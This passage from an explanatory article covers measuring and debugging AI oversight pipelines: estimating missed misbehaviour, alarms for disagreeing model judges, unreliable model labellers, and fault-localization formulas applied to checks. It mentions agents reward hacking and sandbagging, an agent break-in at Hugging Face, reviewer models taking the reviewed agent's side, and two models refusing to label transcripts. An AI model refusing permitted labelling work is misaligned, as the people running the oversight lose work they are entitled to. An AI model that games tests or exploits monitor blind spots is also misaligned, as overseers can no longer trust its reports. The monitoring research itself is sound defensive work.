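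With three checks, the reasoning goes roughly as follows. If the checks err independently, the only reason for their flags to go together is that some items really are bad. Suppose that B's flags go with C's more closely than A's do. Then B must be better than A at telling bad items from harmless ones. Comparing all three pairs shows how good each check is relative to the others, and the pattern across all three together determines how common bad items are. (The method also assumes that each check does better than chance. Otherwise, it can't tell which of the two groups is the bad one.)

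A bad item that all three checks pass looks the same in the data as a harmless item. The model estimates the number of these misses by multiplying the pass rates, as in the any-flag example. If the checks share blind spots and tend to pass the same bad items, the real number may be many times larger.

Ameur and colleagues simulated the effect of shared errors, using three judges to estimate how often an agent succeeds at its tasks. As they made the judges' errors more dependent, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from about 0.9 percentage points to 3.4. When people labelled a random 10% of the sessions instead, the error stayed below 1 point. Reporting a range rather than a single estimate can allow for dependence, but deciding how wide to make the range requires information beyond the judges' verdicts, such as human labels.

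The problem is worse for rare misbehaviour. Suppose that only 500 sessions in a million are bad, that 1% of harmless sessions discuss hacking, and that two of the checks each flag half of those by mistake. The two checks will then agree on mistaken flags far more often than on correct ones, because there are so many more mistaken flags. The hidden group that the model finds to explain this pattern may be sessions about hacking rather than sessions where the agent did something wrong.

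A more cautious approach assumes nothing about how errors are related. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two judges who disagree can't both be right. Suppose two judges each label 100 sessions as bad or harmless, and they disagree on 30. One of them is wrong each time, so together they have made at least 30 errors, and at least one of them has made 15 or more. They therefore can't both be 90% accurate, whatever the right answers are.

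The total number of sessions each reviewer flags can be enough to show that at least one reviewer is below standard. For example, two reviewers might check the same 1,000 sessions, with each required to flag at least 80% of bad sessions and at most 10% of harmless ones. If the first flags 300, it can meet the standard only if at least 223 of the 1,000 sessions are bad, because otherwise it has flagged too many harmless ones. If the second flags 50, it can meet the standard only if at most 62 are bad, because otherwise it has missed too many. No number of bad sessions satisfies both conditions, so at least one reviewer is below standard.

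Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrated the alarm on 25 comparisons between chatbot answers that GPT-4 and a panel of researchers had each graded. The alarm showed that GPT-4 and the panel could not both be right more than half the time on every kind of comparison. A majority vote of human experts confirmed this, with each grader right half the time or less on one kind.

The alarm never goes off when both reviewers meet the standard, so it is more trustworthy than an estimate that depends on independence. But it can't show which reviewer is at fault, so it can only start the search for the weak check. If the reviewers agree, it provides no information, because both may be wrong. If someone uses it to compare the reviewers with a supposed answer key, a mistake in the key may be what sets it off.

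### When the labels themselves are wrong

Nearly all these methods depend on someone correctly judging that an item was bad. People disagree about which items are bad, and there are far too many sessions for people to read, so AI models now do much of the labelling. When METR's investigators examined the break-in at Hugging Face, they had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse them. Hall and Thompson quote the investigators' warnings that these analysis agents were often unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. The investigators also said their methods would not hold up if the analysis agents were deceptive.

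Hall and Thompson measured how well models label transcripts by comparing the models' labels with human ones on a set of METR's transcripts. When each model was allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the harmless transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts.

Even a reviewer this accurate would raise mostly false alarms in a random audit. In the earlier sample of 50,000 passed items, 10 were bad. A reviewer that catches 80% of them would find 8, but it would also flag about 2,500 harmless items. Counting every flag as a miss would give an estimate of about 50,000 misses in the million instead of 200. A standard correction subtracts the expected false alarms, but it requires a very precise false-alarm rate. If the rate is really 5.1% instead of 5%, the corrected estimate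 will be about 1,300 misses too high. Hall and Thompson conclude that model reviewers are useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, even where they can't catch every case. That is reasonable for common behaviour, but for something this rare, people have to confirm what the model flags.

Labelling errors can also make a particular check look better than it is. Suppose B passes 200 of 1,000 bad items, and the company labels items with a model closely related to B. This model recognises 95% of the bad items that B flagged but only 40% of those that B passed. The table will then contain 840 known-bad items, of which B passed 80. B's pass rate will appear to be 9.5% instead of 20%, and B will look like the better check, because the table omits 120 of its 200 misses.

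Measuring the labeller's error rates once and correcting for them isn't enough, because the rates can differ between agents. In November 2026, Ameur and colleagues showed that this can happen even if the judge isn't told which agent it is judging, because different agents produce different sessions. They cite an earlier analysis of three judges that labelled web-browsing sessions as successes or failures. The judges correctly labelled 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of sessions, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. The analysis doesn't show that length itself caused the drop, but the judges would have different error rates on an agent that works in longer sessions.

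The same thing could happen to a labeller that looks for misbehaviour. Suppose tests on an old agent show that the labeller flags 80% of bad sessions and 5% of harmless ones. A new agent misbehaves in 10% of its sessions, but its sessions are longer, and the labeller flags only 40% of the bad ones. It still flags 5% of the harmless ones, so it flags 8.5% of all sessions. Correcting that figure with the old rates gives a misbehaviour rate of 4.7%, less than half the true one.

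Ameur and colleagues compared four agents in a partly simulated benchmark. Applying a single correction to all four left errors of as much as 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Labelling a random sample of each agent's sessions by hand reduced the largest systematic error to under 0.3 points. They therefore recommend this kind of audit by default when there is money for human labels, and suggest using panels of AI judges only as a supplement.

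This advice is harder to follow for rare misses than for success rates. In another of the simulations, people labelled 12% of the sessions and the typical error was about 2 percentage points. That is fine for an agent that succeeds half the time, but it is 100 times the miss rate in the audit example, where 1 passed item in 5,000 was bad. A company that can't afford a much larger audit can at least make new seeded items from the new agent's sessions whenever it changes the agent, so that the labeller's error rates come from sessions of about the right length and style.

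## Building the table and scoring the checks

Once a company has a list of known-bad items, it needs a record of what each check did with each one. The debugging formulas take only yes-or-no entries, so someone has to decide which of a check's possible responses to an item count as being active.

### What to log

For any item, a check either did not run, ran and passed the item, or ran and flagged it. The log below comes from a pipeline with a text filter, a model reviewer with two versions, and a classifier that handles only one language. The numbers in brackets are the scores the checks gave, and a score of 0.50 or more is a flag.

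| Item | Source | Filter | Reviewer | Language classifier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | seeded | passed (0.31) | new version, passed (0.47) | did not run | missed |
| 2 | seeded | passed (0.12) | old version, flagged (0.88) | did not run | stopped |
| 3 | audit | passed (0.44) | new version, passed (0.20) | passed (0.09) | missed |

The log needs the version and settings of each check because a reviewer with a new prompt or threshold is in effect a new component. If the log labels every version only as "reviewer", the scores of a good version and a bad one will average out to a single mediocre score.

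The raw scores help later when someone has to choose a repair. The reviewer's score for item 1 was within 0.03 of the flagging threshold, so a slightly lower threshold would have stopped it. No reasonable threshold would have made the language classifier flag item 3.

Logging why a check did not run also helps. The routing rule may have sent the item elsewhere, an earlier check may have dropped it, or the check may have crashed. A reviewer that times out on very long sessions has a serious weakness, but without a logged reason, those sessions look as if they were never sent to it.

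Debuggers have a similar choice between two and three states. Some tools record only which statements ran. Others record whether the program reached a condition, such as a returned value being negative, and whether that condition was true. *Statements versus predicates in spectral bug localization*, by Naish, Lee and Ramamohanarao, points out that both kinds of record can start from the same raw data but lose different information when the data is added up. For a check, "reached" corresponds to having run and "true" to having passed the item. A company should therefore keep all three states in the log and reduce them to two only when it computes a score.

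### The four counts

Every formula starts from four counts for each component:

| | Pipeline missed the item | Pipeline stopped the item |
|---|---|---|
| Component was active | ef | ep |
| Component was not active | nf | np |

The letters come from software testing, where *e* means executed, *n* means not executed, *f* means a failed test and *p* means a passed test. As before, a passed test corresponds to a stopped item.

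For every component, ef and nf add up to the total number of misses, M, and ep and np add up to the total number of stopped items, S. Yoo, Xie and colleagues (2014) point out in *No Pot of Gold at the End of Program Spectrum Rainbow* that ef and ep therefore determine nf and np once M and S are known.

A component can be a check, one version of a check, one branch of a routing rule, or a tool that shortens transcripts before a reviewer reads them. It only needs to have been active on some items and not on others.

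### Six formulas

*FDG* (2021), a paper on how much each test helps to locate a fault, explains that all the common formulas raise a component's score when its activity coincides with failures and lower it when its activity coincides with successes. The formulas differ in how much weight they give to failures and successes.

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| Tarantula | (ef/M) ÷ (ef/M + ep/S) |
| Ochiai | ef ÷ √(M × (ef + ep)) |
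| Jaccard | ef ÷ (M + ep) |
| DStar | ef² ÷ (nf + ep) |
| Kulczynski2 | ½ × (ef/M + ef/(ef + ep)) |
| Op2 | ef − ep/(S + 1) |

Two percentages make most of these easier to understand. A component's *coverage* is the share of all misses on which it was active, ef/M. Its *miss rate* is the share of the items it was active on that the pipeline missed, ef/(ef + ep).

Tarantula compares how often a component was active on misses with how often it was active on stopped items, and gives 0.5 if the two are equal. Naish, Lee and Ramamohanarao prove in *A Model for Spectra-based Software Diagnosis* that Tarantula ranks components in the same order as ef/ep. Ranking components by miss rate also gives this order, so coverage does not affect a Tarantula ranking.

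Kulczynski2 is the ordinary average of coverage and miss rate. Ochiai is their geometric mean, the square root of one times the other.

Jaccard, the oldest of the six, dates from 1901, when Paul Jaccard used it to compare plant life in different places. It measures the overlap between two sets, here the misses and the items on which the component was active, by dividing the number of items in both by the number in at least one. It ranks components in the same order as the harmonic mean of coverage and miss rate, which stays close to the smaller of the two.

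DStar, which Wong and colleagues developed for debugging, gives extra weight to the number of misses on which a component was active (ef) by raising it to a power, usually 2, as in the table. Op2, which Naish and colleagues call Op, ranks components by ef and uses ep only to break ties, because the fraction it subtracts is always less than one.

### A routed example

Suppose a company seeds its pipeline with 400 known-bad items. Filter Q runs on all of them. To test P, a new version of its model reviewer, the company runs P on 100 items chosen at random and the old version on the other 300. R, the language classifier, runs on the 60 items in its language. Any check that runs can stop an item by flagging it, and the pipeline misses 40 items. A check is "active" on an item if it ran on that item.

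| Component | ef | ep | nf | np | Coverage | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 70 | 10 | 290 | 75% | 30% |
| Q | 40 | 360 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| R | 12 | 48 | 28 | 312 | 30% | 20% |

The old reviewer's counts are 10, 290, 30 and 70, and all six formulas put it last. The other three come out as follows:

| Formula | P | Q | R | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.69 | P, R, Q |
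| Jaccard | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.14 | P, R, Q |
| Ochiai | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.24 | P, Q, R |
| DStar | 11.3 | 4.4 | 1.9 | P, Q, R |
| Kulczynski2 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.25 | Q, P, R |
| Op2 | 29.8 | 39.0 | 11.9 | Q, P, R |

The formulas rank Q and R differently because R has the higher miss rate and Q has the higher coverage. Tarantula ignores coverage, so it puts R higher. Jaccard also puts R higher, because it ranks checks in the same order as the harmonic mean of miss rate and coverage. Q's miss rate of 10% lowers its harmonic mean to 18%, compared with 24% for R. Ochiai uses the geometric mean, which is less affected by one low value, so it puts Q higher. DStar would rank them as Jaccard does if its power were 1, but squaring gives more weight to the difference between Q's 40 misses and R's 12, so it puts Q higher.

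P and Q change places for a similar reason. An ordinary average lets a high number fully offset a low one, and Q's 100% coverage adds 0.50 to its average. Op2 ranks Q first because 40 is more than 30. DStar would also do so if its exponent were 6 or more.

In this example, the company can tell which answer is right because it chose P's items at random, so they should be about as hard as the old version's. The pipeline missed 30 of the 100 items that went to P and only 10 of the 300 that went to the old version. If P had done as well as the old version, the pipeline would have missed about 13 items instead of 40, so the company should look at P first.

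Q's scores contain hardly any information about how good Q is. Tarantula gives exactly 0.50 to any component that runs on every item, and Op2 always ranks such a component above any that was absent from even one miss. Both results would be the same whether Q was an excellent filter or never flagged anything. To learn how good Q is, the company would have to look at Q's verdicts or switch Q off for some items.

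R's scores are also misleading because one flag is enough to stop an item in this pipeline, so running R can't cause a miss. Without R, the pipeline would still have missed those 12 items, along with any that only R flagged. The high miss rate must come from the items themselves, perhaps because the other checks are worse in that language. If the pipeline would have missed 24 of the 60 without R, then R halves the misses, but Tarantula still gives it 0.69.

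A check can have an unusually high miss rate because it replaced a better one, because it gets harder items, or by chance. Random assignment keeps any check from systematically getting harder items, which is why P's scores are meaningful, unlike R's.

Low coverage can also hide a component that deserves attention. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of analysis to find the action that made a team of AI agents fail. In one example, an agent was active in the failed run but in none of the four repeat runs, so a formula based on overall frequency would have given it almost no weight. The paper's own formula also accounts for how common an action is relative to everything that agent does.

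The order can depend on how the company found its misses. Suppose another company has the same counts, but found its 40 misses by auditing 5% of what its pipeline let through. Each of these misses represents 20, so the right values of ef are 600 for P, 800 for Q and 240 for R. Ochiai then gives 0.82, 0.83 and 0.50, which puts Q first. Without the weights, P would be first. Tarantula's scores don't change, because multiplying every miss by 20 leaves the shares the same. The other formulas need the right weights, which is one reason to log how each item was found.

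### What the theory says about choosing a formula

By one well-known standard, Op2 is the best of the six, although it put the wrong check first in the example.

Naish and colleagues compared formulas on a model program with four statements. The program runs either S1 or S2, then either S3 or S4. S4 contains the bug, which produces a wrong result only some of the time. S1 and S2 are correct, but one of them may happen to run in most of the failing tests and look guilty. The researchers considered all possible sets of tests of a given size, gave each the same weight, and worked out how often each formula ranked S4 first, counting a two-way tie as half. With 100 tests, they estimated these success rates from a large random sample:

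| Formula | All sets of tests | Sets where the bug ran in over 90% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Op2 | 97% | 94% |
| Kulczynski2 | 94% | 75% |
| Ochiai | 91% | 65% |
| Jaccard | 89% | 56% |
| Tarantula | 82% | 19% |

Naish and colleagues prove that no formula can do better than Op2 on this model overall. The last column covers only about 0.4% of the sets, but these are the most like a pipeline, where some checks run on nearly everything. On these sets, Tarantula did worse than choosing one of the four statements at random.

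The proof depends on the program having a single fault. If nothing else can cause a failure, the faulty statement must have run in every failing test, so its nf is zero. This suggests two rules. Components with an nf of zero should rank above all others. Among them, the component with the lowest ep should come first, because a faulty component tends to make some tests fail that would otherwise have passed. Op2 follows both rules. Tarantula, Jaccard, Ochiai and Kulczynski2 follow the second but can break the first.

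*A Bayesian Framework for Automated Debugging* (2022) gets the same ranking from probability theory. Suppose that a test fails with probability *p* if it runs the faulty component and never fails otherwise. If every component was equally likely to be faulty at the start, then after the tests its probability of being the faulty one is proportional to

0^nf × p^ef × (1 − p)^ep

A component with an nf of 1 or more gets a probability of zero. When nf is zero, the first term makes no difference, because zero to the power of zero counts as 1. The remaining components all have the same ef, so their probability depends only on ep and falls as ep rises.

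Researchers later asked whether one formula could be best for every program. Xie and colleagues called one formula better than another if it never ranks the faulty statement lower, whatever the program and tests. Yoo and colleagues recount that Xie's team compared 30 formulas and found two groups that none of the others could beat, though neither group beat the other. One group contains Op2, and the formulas in the other are equivalent to ranking by ef alone.

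Yoo and colleagues then proved that no formula is better than all the others. With a single fault, the faulty statement's ef must equal the total number of failures. A formula is unbeatable if it scores every statement with that ef above all other statements. It can rank those top statements in any order, and no order is right every time. Op2 ranks the one with the lowest ep first, which is usually sensible. But a faulty statement that rarely causes failures may run in many successful tests, while a correct statement happens to run in all the failing tests and few others. A formula that ranks the highest ep first would do better there.

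In the routed example, Q is the only check on that edge, so every unbeatable formula must rank it first. The theorems are correct, but their assumption that only one component is at fault doesn't hold. The pipeline missed 10 items that never reached P, so under that assumption P can't be the faulty component.

To drop the single-fault assumption, suppose that items can also get through when the suspect isn't active, at some background rate *q*. The first term of the formula becomes q^nf × (1 − q)^np. With P as the suspect, the best-fitting rates are 30% when it runs and 3.3% when it doesn't. With Q as the suspect, there is nothing to compare, so the best fit is 10% for every item. The results are about 80 billion times more probable with P as the suspect than with Q. Methods for multiple faults drop the assumption in more general ways.

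The rule about nf also makes Op2 sensitive to labeling errors, which is a serious drawback given how often labels are wrong. If someone mislabels one harmless item as a miss, and the faulty component didn't run on it, Op2 will rank that component below any component that runs on every item.

Yoo and colleagues also assume that a component always behaves the same way on the same input and causes failures only by running. But a model reviewer may pass an item today and flag it tomorrow, and a weak check lets failures through by not acting.

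Results on real programs don't follow the theory exactly either. In *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (2021), which used both injected and real errors, Kulczynski2 did best on average, even though it can break the first rule. Yoo and colleagues suggest designing formulas for particular settings or using information beyond the spectrum.

A pipeline of five or ten checks may not need a formula that gives each check a single score. A programmer needs one number to sort 50,000 lines of code, but a team with so few checks can look at coverage and miss rate side by side, and would see at once that Q's coverage is high only because Q runs on everything.

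### When every check sees every item

The choice of formula matters much less in an any-flag pipeline, because all six formulas have the same problems. In the earlier pipeline, for example, A, B and C have pass rates of 40%, 20% and 5%, and together they miss 4 of the 1,000 known-bad items they examine.

If "active" means the check ran, the checks tie under any formula, as they did in the earlier four-item table. Nguyen (2026), in *Spectrum-based Fault Localization for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describes the same problem in teams of AI agents where nearly every role takes part in every run. Nguyen replaces the yes-or-no entry with a weight between 0 and 1, which can be based, for example, on how many messages each role wrote.

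Weights break ties, but they have to measure something relevant. Output length is a poor weight because a reviewer that writes twice as much isn't twice as responsible. The check's own score would be a more natural choice, since a check that gave a missed item 0.49 came closer to flagging it than one that gave it 0.02. But checks may use their scales differently, so 0.49 from a probe may not mean the same as 0.49 from a reviewer.

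If "active" means that the check passed the item, the checks no longer tie:

| Check | Pass rate | ef | ep | nf | np | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 4 | 396 | 0 | 600 | 0.10 |
| B | 20% | 4 | 196 | 0 | 800 | 0.14 |
| C | 5% | 4 | 46 | 0 | 950 | 0.28 |

The strongest check comes first, like the probe in the four-item table, and the formulas show why. Every check passed every missed item, so ef equals M and nf is zero for all of them. Ochiai's formula then simplifies to

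√(M ÷ number of items the check passed)

Dividing both numbers by 1,000 gives √(pipeline's miss rate ÷ check's pass rate). This is √(0.004/0.40) = 0.10 for A and √(0.004/0.05) ≈ 0.28 for C. The pipeline's miss rate is the same for every check, so a lower pass rate always means a higher score.

The other five formulas give the same order, because when nf is zero, each of them gives a lower score as ep rises. This doesn't depend on the checks making independent errors. As long as every check examines every item, one flag is enough to catch an item, and there is at least one miss, each formula gives the highest score to the check that passes the fewest bad items. This follows from the formulas, but no published experiment seems to demonstrate it on a working pipeline. The order also agrees with Birnbaum importance.

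The second rule, which makes Op2 so effective in software, causes this. Among statements that ran in every failing test, the best suspect is the one that ran in the fewest successful tests. Applied to checks that passed every missed item, the same rule selects the one that passed the fewest stopped items, which is the best check in that group.

Using all three states of the log doesn't fix the problem. Cooperative Bug Isolation, a debugging system by Liblit and colleagues, scores each condition in the code by how much more often the program failed when the condition was true than when the program reached the condition, whether true or false. For a check, this is the miss rate among the items it passed minus the miss rate among the items it examined. The scores are 0.6 percentage points for A, 1.6 for B and 7.6 for C, so C, the strongest check, still scores highest.

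When flags count as activity, five of the formulas still give every check a score of zero, so they identify no suspects. Op2 still has its tie-breaker, so it scores A at −0.60, B at −0.80 and C at −0.95, which correctly puts the weakest check first. But this ranking only reflects how many items each check flagged, which anyone could count without a formula.

### When each check sees only what the last one flagged

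If a check counts as active whenever it ran, its score in an escalation chain mostly reflects its position. Every check runs on any item that the chain stops, so ep is the same for all of them and only ef varies. In the earlier chain from A to B to C, A ran on all 544 of the items that the chain missed, B on 144 and C on 24. The formulas therefore rank them A, B, C from most to least suspicious, which happens to be right. But if C went first, it would run on all 544 and rank as the most suspicious, though it is by far the strongest check.

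Counting passes is better here because a single pass drops an item, so each miss counts against the check that dropped the item. No check passes an item that the chain stops, so ep is zero. Tarantula then gives every check a score of 1, and the other five formulas rank the checks by how many items they dropped.

That count still depends on a check's position in the chain. Suppose three checks have pass rates of 10%, 50% and 20%, and 1,000 known-bad items come in. The first check passes 100, the second passes 450 of the remaining 900, and the third passes 90 of the remaining 450. The third check ranks below the first, though it is twice as likely to pass a bad item. Dividing each count by the number of items that reached the check removes the effect of position and gives the pass rate.

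### When to use pass rates instead

| Arrangement | "Active" means it ran | "Active" means it passed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | Every check ties | Strongest check comes first | Pass rate of each check |
| Escalation chain | First check comes first | Order depends on number of items dropped | Pass rate among items that reached the check |
| Routed | Compares the routes | Treats "flagged" and "did not run" as the same | "Ran", with random assignment if possible |

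If the company has recorded each check's verdicts on known-bad items, pass rates are usually better than suspiciousness scores for finding a weak check. They are easier to interpret. They also need much less data, because suspiciousness scores depend on the outcome of the whole pipeline, where the other checks can hide most of the evidence.

Suppose a change to A's settings in the any-flag pipeline doubles A's pass rate from 40% to 80%. The company tests 500 known-bad items with the old settings and 500 with the new ones, and treats the two settings as separate components, which breaks the tie. But B and C stop most of what A passes, so the pipeline misses about 2 items with the old settings and 4 with the new ones. That difference is too small to distinguish confidently from chance. The change is clear in A's own results, because A passed about 200 items with the old settings and 400 with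 the new ones, far too big a gap to be chance.

If each item gets only one check, the check's pass rate is the same as its miss rate, so Tarantula scores and pass rates rank the checks in the same order. The scores aren't misleading in that case, but they add nothing. If the checks get different kinds of items, neither the scores nor the pass rates compare them fairly.

Suspiciousness scores are most useful for components that give no verdicts, such as the tool that shortens transcripts before the reviewer reads them. If the tool sometimes cuts out the incriminating part, the reviewer's pass rate will go up, and the reviewer will look weak. The tool has no pass rate because it neither flags nor passes items, but the log can show whether it ran. A company with several such tools, routing branches and prompt versions could have dozens of possible causes to check, and ranking them by score is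 a sensible way to decide where to look first. If the tool runs only on long transcripts, its score may be high just because long sessions are harder to judge, so it is worth switching the tool off at random for some of the seeded items.

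## How accurate the rankings are in ordinary software

A ranking helps only if the responsible component usually comes near the top. Software engineers have tested this for about twenty years, using programs in which they already know where the fault is. These programs have far more components than any oversight pipeline, so the results mean something different for a pipeline.

### Small programs with planted faults

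Most early evaluations used the Siemens suite, a set of seven C programs of about 140 to 510 lines each. The suite contains 132 faulty versions of the programs, each with one planted fault, and at least 1,000 test cases per program.

An early evaluation of Tarantula on 122 of these versions measured how much code a programmer would read when working down the list from the top to the fault. In 14% of the versions, the programmer would find the fault within the first 1% of the executable code, and in 56% within the first 10%. None of the rival methods did as well. In about 11% of the versions, though, the programmer would read more than 70% of the code, which is worse than reading it in a random order.

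Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2006), in *An Evaluation of Similarity Coefficients for Software Fault Localization*, compared four ranking formulas, including Tarantula and Ochiai. Ochiai gave the faulty block of code (a stretch that runs as a unit) the best average rank in all seven programs, but that rank varied from first out of 110 blocks every time in one program to an average of 25th out of 60 in another. The paper also mentions much better results on television software from Philips, where the faulty block sometimes came first out of 65,000, partly because the researchers could tell so reliably which runs had failed.

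*On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund, 2007) found that a programmer would still have to inspect about 20% of the blocks in the Siemens programs on average. Accuracy stopped improving after about six failing runs, and adding up to 20 successful runs improved it for some programs and reduced it for others. A company whose pipeline rarely misses anything may therefore learn nearly as much from six misses as from sixty, but a poor ranking may stay poor however many more it collects.

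### Why a good percentage can mean a useless list

The *EXAM score* is the share of the code that a programmer has to inspect to find the fault. If the faulty statement has rank *n* in a program of *N* statements, the score is *n*/*N*, so lower is better.

Parnin and Orso, in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, used a program of 4,408 lines in which Tarantula ranked the faulty line 83rd. A programmer following the list would have to reject 82 other lines first, which few would do, even though the EXAM score of about 1.9% looks excellent. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, cite a survey in which 98% of practitioners said a tool was useful only if it put the fault in the top ten.

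Averaging makes the problem worse because it can favor the less useful technique. Suppose one technique puts half of all faults first and the other half 20% of the way down the list, while a second puts every fault 4% of the way down. The second has the better average, 4% against about 10%, but in a program of 50,000 statements it puts every fault in 2,000th place, where nobody will reach it. The first technique finds half of the faults immediately.

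Most researchers now also report *top-N accuracy*, the share of faults for which a faulty statement is among the first N on the list.

### From planted faults to real ones

Pearson and colleagues checked ten claims from earlier papers that one technique was better than another. They used 2,995 artificial faults and 310 real ones from Defects4J, a public collection of bugs that programmers made and later fixed in open-source Java projects. A tool created the artificial faults by making small changes to correct code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign.

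On the artificial faults, seven of the ten claims held up. On the real faults, none did. Four comparisons came out the other way round, and in the other six, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. These are the average EXAM scores for four of the formulas described earlier:

| Formula | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Op2 | 5.03% | 4.76% |
| DStar | 5.10% | 4.04% |
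| Ochiai | 5.14% | 4.05% |
| Tarantula | 5.69% | 4.29% |

Op2, in theory the best formula when there is a single fault, did best of the four on artificial faults and worst on real ones, but all the gaps were small. Ochiai and Tarantula gave the fault the same rank in 232 of the 310 real cases. How well a technique did depended mostly on the fault, and the choice of formula explained no more than 2% of the remaining variation. A company deciding between Ochiai and DStar can therefore pick either.

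Some of the reversals involved *mutation-based fault localization*, a rival method that changes each statement in turn and reruns the tests to see which changes affect the outcome. It does well on artificial faults because another small change can often exactly undo the one that introduced the fault. Real faults are rarely that simple to fix, and Pearson and colleagues report that 76% of real fixes involve several statements and 30% consist of adding new code.

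When code was missing, a technique counted as correct if it pointed to any place where a programmer could have added it. The equivalent for a missing check would be accepting a ranking that pointed to the check next to the gap. That is reasonable for a programmer, who will read the surrounding code anyway, but in a pipeline it could lead an engineer to retrain a check that works.

The results on artificial faults also matter for testing a ranking method on a pipeline. The obvious test is to weaken one check on purpose, for example by raising a probe's threshold, and see whether the method finds it. This is worth doing, but the weakened check is like an artificial fault. A real weakness may be messier, such as a reviewer that fails only when an agent gives a plausible excuse. Finding a deliberately weakened check is little evidence that the method can find a weakness like that.

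### How often the fault is near the top

*An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2018) tested eleven techniques on 357 real faults from Defects4J, in projects averaging 138,000 lines. It ranked both individual statements and methods, which are named groups of statements that do one job. Ochiai and DStar did best overall, with nearly identical results.

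| Technique | Ranking | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | statements | 4% | 31% | 44% |
| Ochiai | methods | 26% | 58% | 68% |
| All techniques combined | statements | 20% | 47% | 57% |
| All techniques combined | methods | 47% | 69% | 76% |

The best-known formulas rank the faulty statement first about one time in 25 and outside the top ten more than half the time.

Ties probably explain much of the low top-1 figure. Statements in the same block always run together, so they have the same four counts and the same score under any formula. Zou and colleagues gave tied statements the rank they would have on average if the tied statements were ordered randomly. If five statements tie for places 3 to 7 and one is faulty, its expected rank is 5. If two of the five are faulty, the first one the programmer reaches has an expected rank of 4.

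Ochiai's top-1 accuracy rises from 4% for statements to 26% for methods, but its average EXAM score gets slightly worse, going from 3.3% to 4.4%. This suggests that the fault moved up mainly because the list was shorter, and that the formula was no better at telling faulty components from sound ones. The rise in top-1 accuracy is therefore weak evidence that Ochiai would do better still on whole checks, which are larger than methods.

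Combining techniques helped far more than changing the formula. Zou and colleagues trained a model to weigh seven kinds of evidence, including crash reports, past bug fixes and the results of mutation. It ranked 72 of the 357 faulty statements first, compared with 16 for Ochiai alone. It ranked 61 first without the spectrum-based scores and 52 without the mutation results. The full combination took about 95 minutes per fault, while a version that left out mutation and one other slow technique took 5 minutes and still ranked 52 faulty statements first.

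Direct evidence was especially useful. When a program crashes, it usually records which code was active at that moment. Among 90 faults that caused crashes, this record alone put the faulty statement first in 22% of cases, compared with 4% for Ochiai. An escalation chain's log similarly shows which check dropped each item, so an engineer should read it before computing any scores.

Even these figures may be optimistic, because the failing tests in Defects4J come from developers, who often write them after understanding the bug. Just, Parnin and colleagues (2018) found in *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair* that automatic repair tools look better when evaluated with tests like these than with tests from users. Known-bad items that a company writes after an incident, when it already knows the cause, could similarly make a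 ranking look more accurate than it is.

### What programmers do with the list

All these measures assume that a programmer reads the list from the top and recognises the fault on sight. Parnin and Orso tested this assumption in 2011. In their main experiment, 24 graduate students had 30 minutes to fix each of two bugs, one in a Tetris game and a harder one in NanoXML, the 4,408-line program mentioned above. Each student had Tarantula's list for one bug and only ordinary debugging tools for the other.

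Students with the list took an average of 12 minutes 42 seconds on Tetris, compared with 14 minutes 14 seconds for those without it. On NanoXML, the times were 20:16 with the list and 22:30 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten strongest students, the list did help on Tetris, where those with it took 8:51 and those without it took 14:28.

Parnin and Orso then gave ten more students the list for both bugs. For one group, they moved the faulty line in Tetris from 7th place to 35th and the one in NanoXML from 83rd to 16th. Neither change had a significant effect, though an experiment with ten people could detect only a very large one.

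The students' behaviour helps explain this. They jumped around the list looking for lines that fitted their own theory of the bug, such as ones that mentioned rotation. In the group whose Tetris fault had dropped to 35th, four students still found it through the 3rd-ranked line, which was in the same function. Recognising the fault was also hard. Of ten students in the main experiment who clicked on the faulty line, only one stopped using the list then. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average.

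An engineer who learns that the model reviewer is the top suspect will have the same difficulty, because the ranking doesn't show whether the fault is in the reviewer's prompt, its threshold or the transcripts it receives.

The list also helped in a way the timings don't measure. Several students without it made the Tetris symptom go away without fixing the fault, and nobody who used the list did this. In oversight, an equivalent patch would block the exact command an agent used in the last incident.

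In *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful*, Xia, Bao and colleagues objected that Parnin and Orso had used students, an old ranking formula and only two bugs. In 2016, they gave 16 real bugs to 36 professional programmers. Programmers with an accurate ranked list took an average of 11 minutes per bug, compared with 16 for those with a mediocre list and 26 for those with no list.

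These differences are large and significant, but the researchers constructed the lists themselves. The accurate list always had the fault in the top five, and the mediocre one always had it between 6th and 10th. According to Zou and colleagues' figures, Ochiai ranks the fault in the top five in 31% of cases and between 6th and 10th in another 13%. If the list saves no time in the remaining 56%, the average time taken would be about 20 minutes, so a real tool would save around 6 minutes rather than 15. It would save less if programmers wasted time on bad lists, as some of Parnin and Orso's students felt they had.

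The two studies are compatible, because a list with the fault near the top saves professionals a lot of time, but existing formulas often fail to produce one. Xia and colleagues also describe a study in which Xie and colleagues gave students 17 debugging tasks and concluded that the tool could weaken their ability to find faults. Those programs had at most 500 lines, so the students may have done better by just reading them.

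Orso later co-wrote *Enlightened Debugging* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which proposes a different kind of tool, an interactive system that combines statistical fault localization with feedback from the programmer during the search.

### Competition from language models

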